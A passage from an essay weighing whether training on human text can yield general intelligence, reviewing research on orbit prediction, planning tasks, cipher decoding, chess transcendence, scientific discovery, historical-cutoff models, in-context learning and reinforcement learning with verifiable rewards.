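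Liu, Sanborn and colleagues did recover it in a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, and traced part of the earlier failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as the tokens for two words. After training, a weighted sum could recover the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only 0.86, which is too rough for computing distances. Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network learned to cope with its own errors.

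It then predicted orbits well, but still by Kepler's method. When it had 100 earlier positions to work from, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal numbers with an R² of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When they gave it only the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly. They are enough for Newton's method, because over a short interval Δt

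next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration to predict the bend correctly.

Liu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose transformer can find a representation of Newton's force without anyone building the law into it. But they restricted the model to the last two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also used numbers instead of tokens and a simpler set of orbits than Vafa and colleagues. A language model that could see only the last two words would be useless, and nobody knows what restriction would serve the same purpose for human reasoning.

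The network with 100 positions predicted better, which is their most awkward finding for the argument. Fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise, while errors in a computed force build up. Kepler's method therefore had the lower training loss. The advantage of Newton's method would show only in unusual cases. If a passing star knocked a planet into a new orbit, a fit to the whole history would mix the old ellipse with the new one, while a computation from the last two positions would soon be right again. A corpus of undisturbed orbits contains no such case, so the preference for Newton's method would have to come from the learner.

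The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. They took a transformer that could predict legal moves and trained it on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. It was no more consistent than a network trained from scratch when different moves led to the same board, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Networks of another design, trained to draw the board, often drew boards with the wrong discs but the right set of legal moves. Li and colleagues had shown that a network can contain a representation of the board that affects its moves, but apparently the network won't necessarily use it for a new task, which matters for general intelligence.

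### A plan that training misses

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed a task on which next-token training fails even when the test examples are just like those in training. Several paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star, and every point has a random number. The model sees a shuffled list of all the links, then the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them.

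Take a star with centre 7 and these three arms:

- 7 → 12 → 4 → 31
- 7 → 20 → 9 → 15
- 7 → 3 → 28 → 11

If the goal is 15, the answer is 7, 20, 9, 15. Only the step from 7 to 20 is hard. To choose 20 over 12 and 3, the model has to start at 15 and trace the links back through 9 to 20. Each point after that has only one link onward, so the model can look up the rest one link at a time.

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict 9, its input already includes 20, so it looks up the link from 20 to 9 without using the goal. Gradient descent finds this shortcut quickly, and the loss on all the later points falls to almost nothing, leaving the first step as the only source of error. Tracing only part of the way back from the goal does not improve the guess at the first step, so no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. A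 model that has to learn parity without the running totals faces the same problem.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a recurrent model called Mamba on many such stars. The models learned to follow an arm but chose it at random, so on a star with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. A perfect predictor would have zero loss, because the links and the goal determine the answer. The guessing model has a loss of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits at the token where it chooses the arm and none at the others.

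The models solved the task when the researchers trained them to write the answer in reverse, as 15, 9, 20, 7. Each step was then a single lookup, and the last one revealed the right arm. Some models also learned the forward version when the researchers hid the correct earlier points during training, so that the models could not use the shortcut.

This example separates the attainment premise from the prediction premise, because the best predictor would use the plan in the data and a transformer can represent that plan, but ordinary training doesn't lead the model to learn it. How often this happens with human text is harder to judge. Writers usually plan an argument before they begin and then present it from the start, so an opening sentence can depend on a conclusion several pages later. But many also describe their plan first, or solve a problem backwards on the page. *Next-Latent Prediction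 Transformers Learn Compact World Models* also reports that its training objective improves planning ahead.

### Traces of the training task

A language model that had learned the function a writer used should apply it equally well to common and uncommon material. Tom McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). One task used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning "Hello" into "Uryyb". The rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much worse with shifts that are less common on the internet than the 13-place shift, although they are no harder in principle.

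McCoy and colleagues expected this from what the models are trained to do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer depends on how well it matches the coded message and on how common it is in text. How common the words are has no effect if a system computes the cipher exactly, because that rules out every other answer, but it has a large effect if the system computes the cipher unreliably. Suppose the unreliable calculation favours the right word over a wrong one by 9 to 1. The right word gets a probability of 9/29, or 31%, if the wrong word is 20 times more common, and over 99% if the right word is 20 times more common.

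People make similar errors, as when a tired proofreader sees the expected word instead of the printed one. But a person who knows the cipher can slow down and apply it letter by letter, which is presumably how the messages in the corpus were encoded. GPT-4 had instead learned an approximation that worked well where training text was plentiful.

GPT-4 is an old model, and its training went beyond text prediction. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on uncommon versions of the tasks. It still made more errors when the right answer was an unlikely sequence of words, and it wrote more reasoning before reaching such answers. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and the improvement doesn't show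 that text prediction alone would have done the same.

### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

All these experiments test particular networks, and later ones may do better. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue more generally that no practical method of any kind can learn human-like behaviour from data. Their proof has the following steps.

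1. Human behaviour is a probability distribution over pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person might do in it.
2. A learner can draw samples from this distribution. The samples contain no errors, and the learner may use any method.
3. To succeed, it must produce a program of limited length whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than chance. It must do so in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.
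4. Such a learner could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the samples come with a guarantee that either some short program fits the distribution perfectly or no short program does better than chance, and the task is to say which. One would run the learner and test its program on new samples. If the program beat chance, the answer would be "perfect".
5. Perfect-vs-Chance is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This step relies on a theorem by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.
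6. Almost all experts believe that no polynomial-time method, even one that uses random choices, can solve every problem in NP.

So the learner in step 3 can't exist unless that belief is wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that their assumptions favour the learner, since real data are full of errors and a machine only slightly better than chance would hardly count as intelligent. They conclude that any system people build with machine learning in the near future will be at most a "decoy" that resembles human cognition in limited respects.

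Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), identifies a gap between the first step and the fourth. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard when the distribution can be anything, including one built to hide the answer to a hard problem. A learner of human behaviour only has to handle distributions that people could produce. The proof works only if these include the hard ones, which van Rooij and colleagues do not show.

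A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases that matter. No fast method is known for finding the prime factors of every large number, but a product of twos and fives is easy to factor. The proof also uses no facts about people, so every step would still hold if one replaced "human behaviour" with "which digit is in this picture", even though networks have read handwritten digits for decades.

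Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repair would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show which distributions qualify. It would also have to account for the inductive biases of real learning systems, which may suit human behaviour much better than they suit an arbitrary distribution. These objections seem decisive against the theorem as a proof about human behaviour, but some human abilities may still be hard to learn from examples.

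Training may fail to find a fast program for human behaviour, even if the speed of human brains shows that one exists. Anyone with the key can compute a modern cipher quickly, yet nobody knows a practical way to find the key from examples of coded messages. How hard a process is to learn depends on how much of its working the examples show. Malach's theorem covers the most favourable case, in which the data include every intermediate step. Human text lies somewhere between that case and the cipher, probably at different points for different abilities.

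## Whether a model of human text is limited to human ability

Even if training finds the processes that produced human text, those processes are human, which might mean that a model can't be more capable than the people who wrote its corpus. Patel suggested such a limit to Sutskever in their 2023 interview. A limit at the human level wouldn't refute the argument from text prediction, which concerns only tasks that people can do. But a model that could only match a typical writer would be poor at specialized work such as law or chemistry. People also discover things that nobody has written down, and a model that couldn't do this would lack an important human ability.

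### Whether predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. But a predictor gets 8633 first and has to factor it, which is much harder and becomes impractical for very large numbers.

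Another example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a list in which each code comes before the text that produced it. A model would have to reverse the function to predict each text from its code.

The same difference appears in more ordinary writing. Scientists run an experiment because they don't know how it will turn out, then report the outcome in a paper's results section. To predict that section accurately, a model would have to predict the outcome without running the experiment. Authors may also spend days revising a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time, with limited computation for each.

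Yudkowsky also considers human mistakes. Suppose a pupil who never carries digits writes 47 + 38 = 75. A predictor that has learned this habit will predict 75, but this doesn't mean it can't add. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who guesses which errors a character would make and performs them. To predict only this pupil, however, the predictor needn't be better at arithmetic than the pupil, because the simplest method is to add without carrying. It needs more ability because the corpus also contains pupils with other habits and teachers who add correctly, so it has to infer who is writing.

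Yudkowsky concluded that "the task GPTs are being trained on is harder than being an actual human". Critics in the comments objected that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is weak evidence of what a limited system will learn from it. One example from the wider debate is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move in advance, encrypted with a strong cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, but a program that ignores the message and plays at random still wins a third of its games without any ability to break codes. A language model trained on the list of primes may likewise learn only that the factors are odd numbers of roughly a certain length.

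People also face tasks with no upper limit, such as predicting what they will see next, so it is misleading to compare perfect performance on a model's task with a person's actual ability. A later reviewer of the post reports that Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to a narrower claim, that being human is not enough to solve the model's task. Another commenter explained this by noting that better predictions still lower the training loss after a model reaches human ability.

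The narrower claim is correct, and it refutes the idea that a model must stop at the human level because humans wrote its data. But it gives no reason to expect any particular model to exceed that level. Whether a model does depends partly on how it makes its predictions. It might predict the outcome of a news story best by forecasting it directly, or by writing out how a careful person would reason about it. In the second case, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to surpass the people it copies.

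### Chess players and majority votes

A model can also outperform its sources by combining them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term in its title as a model scoring higher on average than the best of the people who produced its data. The paper proves that a perfect predictor can't outscore the best person if it draws its answers from its predicted probabilities, in a simple setting where every person is equally likely to answer each question. Such a model behaves like a person picked at random from the group, so its expected score is the group's average.

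The result changes when engineers lower the temperature, which makes the most likely answers even more likely. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. Setting τ to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while setting it to 0.1 turns 60% and 40% into about 98% and 2%. As τ approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which has the same effect as a vote among the people it learned from.

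Votes can be much more accurate than voters. Suppose that three judges answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The probability that at least two are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. A model trained on text from thousands of writers can in effect take a majority vote among them.

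If all the judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many judges there are. Real groups are usually somewhere in between. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, because of a common misconception. Each judge still averages 60%. The majority of a very large group gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the others wrong, so it scores about 80% overall but does worse than the individual judges on the questions affected by the misconception.

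Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the written record of each game, character by character. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They never gave the models the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program whose strength the researchers had measured at three settings. A model lost if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

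At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding blunders. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move. Different players blunder in different ways, so the sensible move is usually the most common one, and at a low temperature the model almost always picks the move it rates most likely. Their measurements fit this explanation. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

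The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make less varied moves, so a vote has fewer random errors to remove. They did find less variety among the stronger players in positions common enough to compare. They say a 1000-rated player may be a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. A vote can correct carelessness, which is the weaker player's main problem, but the stronger player also lacks knowledge that the other voters lack too.

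After about the fifteenth move, most positions in the experiment's data occur only once, so the model cannot simply count which moves players chose in each position. It has to use similar positions to estimate what other players would do. Even so, Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

### Knowledge spread across many writers

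In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues extend the idea beyond removing random errors. They invented facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about others, and trained models on what the experts wrote. In their test of voting, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature.

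Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still be right if the people who know better write more about the subject. Suppose 990 people believe something false about a drug and mention it once each, while ten pharmacists state the truth 200 times each. The corpus contains 2,000 true statements and 990 false ones, so a model that picks the most likely answer will pick the true one. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. In their experiment, a model that learned from experts who each knew just 1% of the facts could become nearly perfect, provided there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

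A model may also answer questions that no single writer could. Suppose one expert knows only who wrote a book, and another knows only where that person was born. Neither can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples in which a single expert had combined two facts. When the model had to combine facts from different experts, it answered 34% of questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it first wrote down the intermediate fact, it got more than 60% right. Prystawski and colleagues found a similar gain in their artificial worlds.

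Together, these mechanisms make it likely that a text predictor can know more than any one person and make fewer careless mistakes. This rules out the best individual writer's abilities as a general limit. But each mechanism relies on knowledge and skills that the people who wrote the corpus already had between them. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

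### The leap to new principles

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can't make the most important kind of scientific discovery. The paper begins with a diagram that Albert Einstein drew in a letter to a friend. The diagram shows a scientist starting from experience, jumping to basic principles, and then deriving consequences to compare with experience. Einstein thought that no chain of logic led from experience to the principles.

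Zahavy describes the jump using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. In *deduction*, someone who knows that rain wets the street and sees rain concludes that the street is wet. In *induction*, someone who has often seen rain followed by wet streets concludes that rain wets them. In *abduction*, someone who finds the street unexpectedly wet guesses that it rained, or proposes a cause that nobody had considered. Zahavy thinks that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but can't yet do the kind of abduction that produces new principles.

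Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He argues that induction couldn't have produced it because there was almost no error to correct. Newton's theory fitted nearly every observation. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that only tried to fit data better would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory, and adding Vulcan would have been a simpler fix than curved space and time. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory's starting principles either, because a deduction needs principles to start from. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if someone supplied those principles.

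According to Zahavy, Einstein found the central principle of general relativity by imagining physical sensations. He pictured a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates steadily through deep space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. The physicist cannot tell from inside the lift whether it is accelerating or at rest under gravity, and Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity were the same. Zahavy holds that this step drew on the remembered feeling of weight, which a language model has never had. He recommends giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in, at least for research in the physical sciences.

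*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar contrast. When people imagine a physical event, their experience of the world limits what they imagine. A language model simulates the event in words, and nothing keeps one version of it consistent with another.

Zahavy is probably right that improving the fit to astronomical data would not have led to general relativity. But a corpus from 1907 would also have contained the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and the newer field theories, which Zahavy agrees a model might detect. It would have contained many descriptions of falling and of being heavy, too. His claim about the body is even weaker, because Einstein had never fallen from a roof or ridden a lift through deep space. He had to work out what would happen in those situations from what he already knew, and much of that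 knowledge was available in writing.

### Discovery without a body

Several replies to Zahavy appeared within months. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, discuss Max Planck, who introduced the idea that energy comes in separate units in 1900. Physicists wanted to know how much light a hot object gives off at each frequency. In classical physics, each possible vibration has an average energy of kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no limit to how high the frequencies go, so the total energy comes out infinite. Planck assumed that a vibration of frequency ν can only gain or lose energy in units of hν, where h is another constant. Its average energy is then

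hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

This is 0.95kT, close to the classical value, when hν is a tenth of kT, but only 0.00045kT when hν is ten times kT. The high frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total is finite.

Planck's assumption had no basis in the physics of the time, and he didn't need to imagine any bodily sensation to make it, so it is a good counterexample to the claim that new principles always require embodied simulation. It is a less convincing example of discovery without data. Balani and Panda say that no dataset pointed to the new principle, but also that Planck already had a formula that fitted the measurements. Because he could look for assumptions that would produce that formula, he had a clearer target than Einstein had in 1907.

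Balani and Panda also report Zheng-Xin's reply that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a mostly deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the lift thought experiment wasn't the only way to general relativity. But quantum field theory didn't exist in 1907, and Feynman already knew which equations he wanted to reach.

Balani and Panda think models lack something else, a physical penalty that grows with the size of an error and eventually forces a thinker to give up a principle. A trained model uses no more energy to write a false sentence than a true one. In an experiment they cite, a 70-billion-parameter model answered 100% of familiar physics questions correctly but only 17% of unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about the next token hardly changed. This is a serious weakness, because a scientist has to notice when a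 theory is failing. But there is no reason the penalty must be physical. Planck's failed calculations presumably took no more energy than his successful ones, and the training loss already penalises a model's errors until training stops.

Farmer (2026) argues in *Abduction Without a Body?* that a thinker can sometimes form a new scientific hypothesis without a body. He focuses on the discovery that two ideas from different fields are the same. Scientists in unrelated fields often draw similar diagrams because the underlying mathematics is similar, so a system can notice the match by comparing the diagrams. Farmer accepts that people with bodies invented these ways of drawing, but he argues that using them doesn't require a body. The same reasoning supports learning from text, which also preserves what people with bodies worked out.

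Farmer's evidence is a single episode from July 2026. He gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a diagram of a theory about the lasting effects of gravitational waves and told it to search the web for similar-looking images. The model proposed that the theory shares a mathematical structure with a method astronomers use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies, then checked the match. Farmer supplied the search strategy, and nobody has independently confirmed the result. The model could also process images and search the web, so the episode doesn't show what text prediction alone can do.

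Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to test one part of the jump exactly. They gave fourteen models puzzles with an obvious solution, then added conditions that ruled it out. In the simplest puzzle, the model has to describe a hidden set, and the obvious answer is a set with one element. The added conditions require an operation that

- leaves one marked element where it is,
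- moves at least one other element,
- returns everything to its place when done twice.

The set may have at most three elements. The only solution is one element that stays put and two that swap places.

Across 13,300 answers to puzzles with added conditions, the models gave the obvious solution only once. On one group of puzzles, three commercial models solved 159 of 162. So models can construct an unusual answer when the conditions rule out the obvious one. But Shi and colleagues stated those conditions in advance, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself what conditions a better theory of gravity should satisfy. Shi and colleagues leave that harder step for later work.

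### Models that have read only old text

Today's models can explain general relativity because thousands of textbooks do, so asking one to invent the theory tests very little. A fairer test would be to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it could make that discovery. Researchers have begun to build such models, often for historical research.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) compares three ways of getting a model to write like someone from the past. Prompting a modern model to do so didn't produce convincing text. Training a modern model further on old text may still leave it with later ideas from its original training. A new model, GPT-1914, was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It had no later ideas, but it was small and wrote less fluently and coherently than real writers of the period.

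Even a carefully chosen corpus can contain text from after its cutoff date, such as a modern preface in a reprinted book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this leakage by measuring how well TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, and other historical models predict descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models' loss began to rise around their cutoff dates and was higher overall for later events, as expected if they hadn't read about those events. However, a modern AI model helped choose the events, so the list favours those that are well known today.

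A rise in loss on later events doesn't prove that a corpus stops at its stated cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. Its developers tested it on histories written after 1840 that recount events year by year, and measured its loss on each year. The loss began to rise gradually before 1840, partly because most of the corpus's court chronicles end in 1820 and the chronicle of the next emperor's reign was not written until 1856. Models trained on other collections of old text showed a similar rise, even when their corpora did not end in 1840.

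For scientific discoveries, the cutoff has to apply to everything that goes into the model. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a set of models for scientific papers and patents, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. The developers dated each document by the latest time it could have been written, so that a text revised in 2018 couldn't enter the 2015 model. For each year, they also rebuilt the software that cuts text into tokens, because a token for a term invented later would reveal something about the future. These models fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, but a fair test of next-token prediction would need the same precautions.

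These tests check whether historical models contain information about later events, not whether the models could work out a later discovery. Leakage of later text into the training data matters even more for discovery, because a single sentence can reveal the answer. If a 1920 preface in a supposedly pre-1907 corpus mentions that gravity bends starlight, a model that predicts the bending may only be repeating the preface. Mossel, a mathematician, similarly argues in *The Refutability Gap* that outsiders can't verify that a current model's finding is new when they can't search its training data.

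The experimenter can leak the answer too. Someone who asks whether gravity and acceleration might be the same thing has already given the model Einstein's idea. An experimenter who collects 10,000 guesses and picks out the right one has used knowledge that nobody had in 1907. A fair test would have to set the questions and scoring method without using the later theory. For example, the experimenter could ask the model to resolve known conflicts in the physics of its time and check its proposals only against evidence from that period.

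A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1907 than developers use to train a modern model. A small model that can barely hold a conversation would fail whether or not text prediction can lead to new principles. Most physicists of the time had read much the same papers as Einstein and didn't discover general relativity, so a model could match nearly all of them and still fail.

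## Learning beyond the corpus, and what reinforcement learning adds

Learning something absent from the corpus does not require Einstein's ability. People routinely learn things that are new to them, such as an office's filing system or an unfamiliar card game. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so by his definition this is the ability that matters, and a model without it would not satisfy the sufficiency premise.

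### Skill that comes from data

Chollet objects that enough data can produce skill without intelligence, as in Block's table of stored conversations. A single test score can't distinguish skill from intelligence. Suppose one player wins 80% of the time at a new card game on the first evening and needs 1,000 more games to reach 90%. Another starts at 10% and reaches 90% after 20 games. The first player would score higher on a test that evening, but may already have known a similar game. By Chollet's definition, the second player is more intelligent because they needed far less experience to improve.

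Evolution gave people a head start by shaping the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Supporters sometimes say that training on text does the same for a model, but the comparison is weak because a model can store far more detail than a genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes for the entire body, while a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The genome had little room to store what particular ancestors saw, so much of what evolution passed on about the mind had to be general, such as a way of learning. A language model has room for a great many particulars, so its good performance doesn't show that it acquired a way of learning.

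### Learning from a prompt

Language models can pick up new tasks after training ends. A user can put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model will often continue the pattern, even though its parameters don't change. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Patel and Pavlick relied on it when they gave GPT-3 a rotated set of compass directions. If the right function takes examples as input and returns what a good learner would conclude from them, it is itself a learning procedure.

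Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a reason why next-token prediction would produce such a procedure. Ordinary documents stay on one subject for long stretches, so a model predicts them better if it infers what they are about. Worked examples in a prompt likewise share a task. The best forecast of the next answer averages over the possible tasks, giving more weight to those the examples make more probable, just as a perfect predictor averages over what nobody wrote down.

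Suppose the prompt begins "3 → 6", and the corpus makes "add three" four times as likely as "double". The best guess for 5 is then 8. A second example, "5 → 10", rules out adding three, so the best guess for 7 is 14 instead of 10.

Xie and colleagues tested the account on a small artificial corpus called GINC. Transformers and an older recurrent design both learned in context after training on it. Larger models did this better than smaller ones even when their training loss was the same, another case where an ability can't be read from the loss. The models also shared two flaws with large language models. Their answers depended on the order of the examples, which wouldn't affect an ideal learner's answers if the examples were independent, and they sometimes did better with no examples.

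In the arithmetic case, the model already knew both rules and only had to recognise which one applied. If in-context learning never went further, Chollet could fairly describe it as retrieving old skills. But *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that transformers imitated the ideal Bayesian predictor even on classes of functions absent from their training. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) reviews theoretical work on how this is possible. A suitable transformer can carry out gradient-based learning, the kind used to train networks, while it processes a prompt.

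A small case shows how. The task is to find the multiplier w in y = wx from two examples, in which x = 1 gives 3 and x = 2 gives 6. Start from w = 0, so that the errors are 3 and 6. Multiply each error by its x, add them up, and scale the total by a step size of 0.2:

w = 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3.

For a new input of 4, the prediction is 12. The same prediction can be written without w:

0.2 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 12.

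The prediction weights each earlier answer in proportion to the product of its input and the new input. A simplified attention layer computes such weighted sums, so it can take a step of gradient descent without changing its parameters. The procedure would work just as well for a multiplier that never appeared in the corpus, such as 3.7164.

In-context learning can also be fast. When the data come from one of N sources, the 2023 survey bounds the error after τ tokens of context by log(N)/τ. As in the argument about Solomonoff's predictor, if the true source starts with 1/N of the weight, the total extra loss is at most log₂ N bits. For a million sources this is about 20 bits, or an average of 0.02 bits per token over 1,000 tokens. The bound doesn't help if the true source isn't among the N. It also excludes error from what the model failed to learn about tasks during training, which the analysis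 counts separately.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian account to large language models. It treats examples in a prompt as evidence that changes a model's belief about which concept applies, and directly editing the model's activations as another way to change that belief.

Models usually predict a document better the further they get into it, but this alone is weak evidence of in-context learning. A very large table of word sequences would improve too, because longer sequences have fewer possible continuations. In-context learning also depends on the corpus, since a model trained only on ten-word documents wouldn't learn to use evidence from ten pages earlier. The convincing cases are ones where the answer can't come from a table, such as the rotated compass or a multiplier nobody has written down.

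### When the context ends

A person who works out the filing system on Monday still remembers it on Tuesday, but a model with fixed parameters retains nothing from the conversation unless someone saves it and supplies it again.

Forgetting can greatly reduce a model's performance even within a single task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored puzzlingly low with the official test software. The score tripled when OpenAI's own software retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The model was the same in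 both tests, so much of the improvement came from its access to earlier reasoning and conversation.

Engineers can supply some of a model's memory from outside, for example as notes, which weakens the objection about memory. Notes work well for rules that fit in a few lines, but they replace practice less well. A radiologist who has examined 10,000 scans has learned distinctions that no set of notes contains, and a model can improve in that way only if its parameters change.

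### Learning from consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued for that kind of change in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think AI systems should learn mainly from what happens when they act, instead of from records of what people did. Sutton made a similar case in an interview with Patel that year. A text predictor learns what a person would say, but it gets no feedback from the world on whether saying it was a good idea.

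The clinic with hidden severity shows why such feedback is useful. If a system could randomly choose which 100 of 200 patients received the drug, the two groups' recovery rates would differ by about 15 percentage points on average. That gap is a little over twice the typical sampling error, so the system would learn more about whether the drug works from those 200 patients than from a billion of the clinic's notes.

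Games provide the best-known support for the position. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from a team led by Silver, learned Go only by playing against itself, without records of human games, and became stronger than any human player. But it had advantages that most learners lack. A program can play millions of games of Go quickly, and even random play produces a winner every time, so it has results to learn from at the start.

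Reinforcement learning on text can't start from random output. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, and a system that wrote at random would never produce a proof that a checker could reward. But a base model that finds a correct proof once in 100 attempts gets its first reward almost immediately. Patel made this argument more generally when he replied to Sutton that imitation gives a system a starting point for learning from experience.

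Trial reports and error messages in the corpus record what happened when somebody acted. Sutton's objection that imitation doesn't yield knowledge, because nothing in the training defines what is true, therefore goes too far. But these records show the results of other people's actions, so the corpus will contain no correction for a model's mistake that no person would make.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

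The most widely used form of learning from consequences in language models is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It was the main advance behind systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, each with reasoning and a final answer.
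2. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and awards 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. An update makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

Reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise its average reward. In a common version, the update depends on how far each attempt's reward is above or below the average for its group. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones count +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The reward depends only on the answer, so nobody has to write or mark the reasoning. The method can therefore strengthen ways of reasoning that no person demonstrated.

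If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 0.8%. The method works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally, so its results depend heavily on what the model could do before this training began.

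### Whether the abilities were already there

This dependence raises the question of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out ones the base model already has. Yue and colleagues tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, the measure also captures problems that the model solves only occasionally.

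Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

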